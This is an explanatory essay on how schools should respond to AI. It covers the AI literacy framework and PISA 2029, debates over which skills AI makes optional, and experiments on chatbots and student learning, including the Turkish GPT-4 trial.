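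The two sides are now closer than their tone suggests. Sweller and colleagues want full explanations for beginners and more independent problem-solving later, and they don't mind if others call that a mix. De Jong and colleagues accept that direct instruction suits basic facts and procedures, and that some of guided inquiry's success may come from the explanations it includes. A newer paper, *Why not have the best of both worlds?* (de Jong, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025), builds principles of direct instruction into guided inquiry lessons. EducationHQ reports that Australasian science education researchers also want a mix of student-led and teacher-framed work.

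Nobody in this dispute defends leaving beginners to discover science unaided. The unit on neighbourhood noise is therefore a good way to begin, as long as the teacher explains waves clearly when the students need it. The Spotlight gives no advice on when that is. Sweller and colleagues also agree with the workshop participants that a student is not a small scientist, but they see this as a reason for more explanation rather than, as the participants did, for more meaningful questions.

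Most of the studies in the dispute measured whether students understood scientific concepts. The experts at the workshop cared at least as much about joy, civic life and a sense of how science works. A teaching method could be slightly worse for understanding concepts but better for these other goals, so a country that adopted the experts' goals would have to measure all of them.

### The AI goal becomes a framework and a test

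Understanding AI critically is the only goal on the list that is there because of AI, and it is the one policymakers have taken furthest. The OECD and the European Commission published a draft AI literacy framework in May 2025, the same month as the Spotlight, and presented the final version on 18 June 2026. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* describes it as a common reference for primary and secondary schools, with 19 competences in four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it.

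The full text, the OECD / European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), gives classroom examples for each competence at three levels. To practise evaluating AI's output, students plan a visitor's day in their home town and check AI's restaurant recommendations against other sources. To practise deciding when to use AI at all, they walk to corners of the room labelled "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure" and defend their choice. Victor Lee, one of the seven experts, describes language models in the text as a possible "creativity amplifier".

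These exercises suit an AI whose mistakes a teenager can catch, such as an outdated recommendation about their own town. Students couldn't check the AI in the workshop's scenario this way, because it reasons about science better than the experts whose work they would consult. They would have to judge it indirectly, by its record, who made it and whether independent systems agree. The competences on how AI systems work and whose interests they serve begin to prepare students to do that.

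In 2029, PISA will add an assessment of Media and AI Literacy. Media & Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students' Media and AI Literacy* describes simulated online environments that include social media and generative AI tools. In *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, the first draft of the plan, Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026) ask how well students can analyse, evaluate and create content, and act ethically and responsibly. They explain that the test takes a broader view of media than the framework does but covers less of the technical side and fewer uses of AI outside the media. A student could therefore do well on the test without showing much grasp of how AI is changing science.

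Couture, Martini and Robertson (2025), in *Why we should be skeptical of the hasty global push*, object to the whole effort. They argue that the concepts are vague and that the OECD committed itself to a test before the public could form an informed view. They also note that Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft sit on the advisory committee of TeachAI, a project that contributed to the framework. By their count, the draft mentioned AI 442 times and teachers 10 times. Frequent mentions of AI are expected in a document about AI literacy, but 10 mentions of teachers is low for a document about schools.

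*Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026), an announcement with the same title as the framework, reports that more than 2,000 people in over 100 countries commented on the draft. The revisions made in response added the classroom examples and more on deciding not to use AI. These changes address much of the complaint about teachers, but not the companies' influence or the date of the test. If as many countries take part as in 2025, the test will be given in 91 countries and will do more than any framework to determine what "AI literacy" means in practice.

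It is also the kind of standardised assessment that the workshop's experts saw as an obstacle. The experts had hoped AI would reduce the influence of economic arguments on the curriculum, but AI literacy, the goal they added because of AI, is now promoted partly on economic grounds. Presenting the framework, Commissioner Roxana Mînzatu called AI literacy essential for "Europe's competitiveness" as well as for democracy and social cohesion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU, OECD unveil AI literacy plan to redefine classrooms* (2026).

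In the OECD's PISA 2025 results, only about three-quarters of students reached the baseline in science, which means they can explain familiar phenomena and interpret straightforward data. In reading, students got worse at evaluating information and making connections across several sources, two of the skills a competent outsider most needs.

The OECD's findings on AI are mixed. Students who didn't use it for specific schoolwork tasks outperformed those who did, but frequent users did slightly better when they also had chances to learn AI literacy. These are correlations, and better schools may simply offer more such chances. Advantaged students were also more likely to have these chances, so the students school science has served worst are again the least likely to get them.

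## Should schools still teach skills that AI has mastered?

The Spotlight leaves open what schools should do about skills that AI already has. Schools have to divide their hours between two groups of skills. Foundation skills, such as literacy and numeracy, are the basis for later learning. AI-complementary skills stay or become valuable because AI lacks them or because they help people use AI well. The OECD team doesn't rank one group above the other. Morten Rosenkvist, the Norwegian official at the workshop, came closest to posing a choice between them when he asked whether schools need to teach reading as usual if language models can summarise and explain a text. He also asked what would be lost by doing nothing. The Spotlight doesn't record a reply to either question.

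### Outscoring AI or working with it

In the OECD's 2023 report *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*, Elliott's team suggested that education could raise people's skills above AI's level or teach people to work with AI.

The panel of experts had put the AI of 2021 at about Level 3 in literacy, so workers had to reach Level 4 or 5 to stay ahead. Adults at those levels can interpret and critically evaluate complex texts. Finland had the largest share of workers at Level 4 or 5, with 25%, followed by Japan with 24%, and the median country had 10%. Numeracy was similar, with 21–22% in the best countries and 12% in the median one. The skills of working adults had hardly changed in decades. A typical country would have to more than double its share in literacy to match Finland, where three-quarters of workers were still no better than AI.

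Also, once AI answers every question on a test correctly, as the panel forecast for 2026, nobody can outscore it, however good the schools are. The OECD accepted this and wrote that education might then have to shift towards teaching people to use AI effectively.

The report also suggests concentrating on the parts of reading that AI does worst. The panel thought AI could answer 94% of the questions that involve finding information in a text, but only 44% of those that involve evaluating it. The OECD concluded that better evaluation skills would give people an important advantage over machines. But by its own figures, the average adult had only a 37% chance of answering an evaluation question correctly, slightly worse than AI. The report also says people need evaluation skills to recognise misinformation. That is a better reason to teach them, because it holds even if AI evaluates texts better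 than people do.

The same is true of its argument that literacy and numeracy support analytic reasoning and further learning. Students need both for these purposes, however well AI reads. Both also take a long time to learn, whereas most people learned to use computers and the internet fairly quickly. If working with AI turns out to be as easy to learn, schools can leave more of it until later and spend the early years on reading and arithmetic.

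### What if AI learns some skills first?

How much schools should change also depends on which skills AI acquires first. Marc Fuster Rabella's 2025 working paper for the same OECD project, *Evolving AI capabilities and the school curriculum*, develops scenarios for schools from Elliott's three groups of capabilities: basic ones such as reading, professional ones such as medicine or plumbing, and common ones such as handling objects.

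| AI advances fastest on | What schools would do |
|---|---|
| Common capabilities | Keep most of the content and bring more people to a higher level |
| Basic capabilities | Put more weight on professional ones, if students can learn these without the basics |
| Professional capabilities | Put more weight on basic ones and less on training for occupations |
| Basic and professional capabilities | Rethink how long schooling lasts and how it works |
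| All three | Rethink what school is for, since many people could lose their work |

If robots take over the lifting and sorting that make up most of a warehouse worker's job, the worker needs more education to move into a job that depends on reading or technical knowledge. But extra years of school lead to fewer jobs if AI takes over the reading and technical knowledge instead, while people are still needed for the lifting.

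The workshop's scenario belongs in the fourth row, where AI advances on basic and professional capabilities together. The AI of late 2026 roughly belongs there too, since it is much further ahead in mathematics than in physical work. Elliott's guidance for this case is no more specific than the table, so a ministry couldn't do much with it.

The second row has a different problem, which is that schools may not be able to replace one group of skills with another. A medical student, for example, learns pharmacology largely by reading, which is a basic capability. Fuster Rabella asks how essential basic capabilities are for developing professional ones, but leaves the question open. If they are essential, schools have to teach them even when no employer would pay for them alone.

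He thinks that if AI masters everything, the answer depends on what people want from school. Those who see it mainly as preparation for jobs would have the least reason to keep the current curriculum. Those who value the academic disciplines could keep teaching them, because physics, for example, explains the world even if AI does the calculations. Those who care most about children's personal growth or social reform might give up the standard sequence of subjects.

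### What calculators did to arithmetic

Schools faced a smaller version of this question when pocket calculators spread in the 1970s. Calculators allow cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to do part of a task's mental work. Critics feared that children would come to depend on them, while supporters wanted to use the time saved for realistic problems. In 1980 the American National Council of Teachers of Mathematics recommended less pencil-and-paper calculation with numbers of more than two digits, and more estimation and data interpretation.

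Fuster Rabella reports that in 1986 about a fifth of American middle-school students and just over a quarter of high-school students had access to calculators in mathematics lessons. By 1992 the figures were 81% and 92%. The share of eighth graders (aged about 13) allowed to use calculators in mathematics tests rose from 33% in 1990 to 70% in 1996.

By the turn of the century, eighth graders whose classes used calculators more often tended to do better on national tests, though there was no significant relationship among fourth graders. These results are weak evidence on whether children could still multiply by hand, because they are correlations and the tests covered problem solving and understanding of concepts.

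Schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived. A study of curricula in 19 countries and jurisdictions found that arithmetic and algebra largely kept their place while probability and statistics became more prominent. Teachers still usually expect children to master basic arithmetic before they use a calculator. The precedent therefore supports cutting long drills once a child has learned a skill, but not removing the skill from the curriculum.

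Calculators also couldn't do the harder part of mathematics, so the curriculum could move up to it. Fuster Rabella doubts that this will work again, because AI can already do much of the more advanced work that schools would teach instead.

### Handing over spelling and sentences

His main example is writing. Young writers have to plan what to say while they form letters and spell words, which all uses working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. A child struggling to spell "neighbour" may forget what they wanted to say about the neighbour. In studies comparing dictation with handwriting, young children who dictated produced longer and better texts.

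Fuster Rabella therefore suggests that AI could take over spelling, punctuation, handwriting or typing, and even sentence construction. It could also help students find ideas and revise drafts. Students would then spend more lesson time on planning, argument, the needs of different readers and discussion with classmates. He expects students with dyslexia and similar difficulties to benefit most.

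To illustrate this, he describes a class of roughly 9- to 12-year-olds writing stories about robots. In the version without AI, the children draw their robots, write the stories, comment on each other's work and revise. In his AI version, they ask a program for diagrams, descriptions and a first draft. After their classmates comment, they choose which suggestions the AI should work into the text, so a child could finish the project without writing a sentence.

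One of the three objections he considers is that students would have to spend the time they save on learning to write prompts, and that some would be better at it than others. He replies convincingly that a good prompt gives context, examples and clear steps, which a writer should think about anyway, and that newer models need less careful instructions.

Another objection is that students who stop writing will stop thinking. Fuster Rabella points out that several of the best ways to study, such as recalling facts from memory or explaining an idea to someone, don't require writing, while copying notes word for word does little good. AI can also set quizzes and ask follow-up questions. But he concedes that people often clarify an idea while working out how to phrase it, and that losing this practice altogether would be harmful. That is a good reason to leave sentence construction off his list.

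The last objection is that spelling and handwriting help children learn to read, because spelling teaches them which letters stand for which sounds and handwriting helps them recognise letters. He replies that researchers disagree about why handwriting helps, that the importance of spelling varies between languages, and that schools have long taught reading and writing separately. None of this shows that children would learn to read equally well without spelling practice. He also thinks spelling lessons may matter more in some languages, including English, which has irregular spelling.

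The paper is a non-systematic review. Fuster Rabella chose the literature without a fixed search procedure, so he could have missed studies with contrary findings. He wants curriculum developers to follow AI's progress and accept that some basics may in time become "optional for some", but he doesn't recommend immediate reform.

### The case for knowing things yourself

The best argument against offloading starts from the same limit on working memory. A child can get round that limit by leaving spelling to a machine, or by practising until spelling takes no effort. Practice works too. Fuster Rabella cites research in which explicit teaching of handwriting and spelling improved the length, fluency and quality of children's writing.

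People can also use a practised skill for other purposes. As John Sweller and his colleagues argued in the dispute over inquiry teaching, the limit on working memory applies to new items, and what people already know well takes up much less space. Someone who knows what insulin does can follow a doctor's explanation of a new treatment, but someone who has to ask an AI about insulin, then glucose, then the pancreas will probably lose track of the explanation, even if every answer is correct. Knowledge also helps people realise that there is something to ask.

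People also need skill to check AI's work. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues compare this with flying, where America's aviation regulator advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly when it failed. This argument gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable, and it no longer applies in the workshop's story about Jane and her nurse. The argument from memory still applies there, because it doesn't depend on AI making mistakes.

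### A trial with nearly 1,000 students in Turkey

Experiments can show whether students who practise with AI still acquire a skill, which matters for any skill schools decide to keep, but they can't determine which skills are worth having.

In the best-known trial, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 students in about 50 mathematics classes at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. The classes were in grades 9 to 11, and each grade had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students then practised on a set of problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem resembled one from the practice set, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

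The classes differed only in what they used during practice. One group used their notes and textbooks. Another also had "GPT Base", a plain chat program built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but came with the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints instead of answers.

| | Textbooks only | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
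|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score, out of 100 | 28 | 42 (48% higher) | 65 (127% higher) |
| Exam score without help, out of 100 | 32 | 27 (17% lower) | 32 (no clear difference) |

Students with GPT Base, the plain chatbot, did much better in practice than students with textbooks, but worse in the exam. Those with GPT Tutor did better still in practice, but learned no more than the textbook group. The GPT Base students didn't realise they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor students thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

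Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4's mistakes explained little of the harm to students' exam results, even though it gave the right answer to the practice problems only about half the time. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that students were using it as a crutch. A more accurate model wouldn't fix this, and might make it worse by giving students less reason to try the problems themselves.

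Fuster Rabella argues that tools like calculators and AI narrow the gap between stronger and weaker students. In Turkey, both chatbots narrowed the gap during practice but not in the exam.

The trial was limited to one school, one subject and a model from 2023. Each exam came straight after the practice, so it measured what students learned in one session, not what they remembered months later. The final version, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 with the same main results.

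The OECD has since used the trial to warn governments. In the editorial of its *Digital Education Outlook 2026*, Secretary-General Mathias Cormann writes that tools which give direct answers can improve students' work without improving their learning. He describes both chatbots and then reports that students did 17% worse once they lost access, but that figure applies only to the plain chatbot. The tutor did no measurable harm, a difference that matters to schools deciding what to buy.

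### When AI help does lead to learning

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a more positive result from an experiment at Middlebury College in the United States. The 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half the laboratory sessions allowed AI, and about 70% of the students in those sessions used it. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI averaged 7.2 percentage points more than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays without help.

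How students used AI seemed to matter. Most asked it to explain things, and their advantage lasted. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays on the day but did no better a week later. The students chose how to use it, so differences between them may partly explain the results. About 9% of the users mainly had AI do the work, probably fewer than ten people.

The results of the two experiments are compatible. The Turkish students were practising a skill, and getting answers from the chatbot replaced the practice. The undergraduates were learning facts and ideas, and they could already read and write well enough to learn from an explanation.

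Trials with specially designed tutors are also fairly encouraging. Vanzo et al. (2025), in *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, replaced ordinary English homework with GPT-4 sessions in a trial with four high-school classes. The students liked the sessions and learned no less than with ordinary homework, and one group learned more. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) found immediate benefits from an AI mathematics tutor in British classrooms, but didn't measure long-term learning. The tutor worked from questions with precise answers and from checked explanations of common errors, so people had done much of the teaching in advance, as with GPT Tutor.

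Ordinary use at home probably looks more like GPT Base. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that were easy to give to a chatbot with problems that were harder to give to one, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that AI reduced both study time and the knowledge students gained. Nobody assigned students to use AI, so the study is weaker evidence than a trial that AI caused these effects, but it covers far more students in normal conditions. One of the researchers, Rismanchian, told FutureEd's *From the Field* that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* also cites three experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which people did better work in mathematics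 and reading with AI, but were less persistent and performed worse when they continued without it.

Studies of adults at work give some support to learning a skill before handing it to AI. Contractor and Reyes cite one in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In another, software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a test taken without AI. A third study fits less well, because adults with less education kept some of their gains on a follow-up task without AI. On balance, this evidence favours teaching the basics first and giving students more AI as they advance, much as schools did with calculators.

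The people in these studies could already read, but Rosenkvist asked about teaching reading itself. For children of five or six, the evidence is still mostly older research on dictation, handwriting and spelling. That research supports letting a struggling child dictate a story, but not ending the child's spelling lessons.
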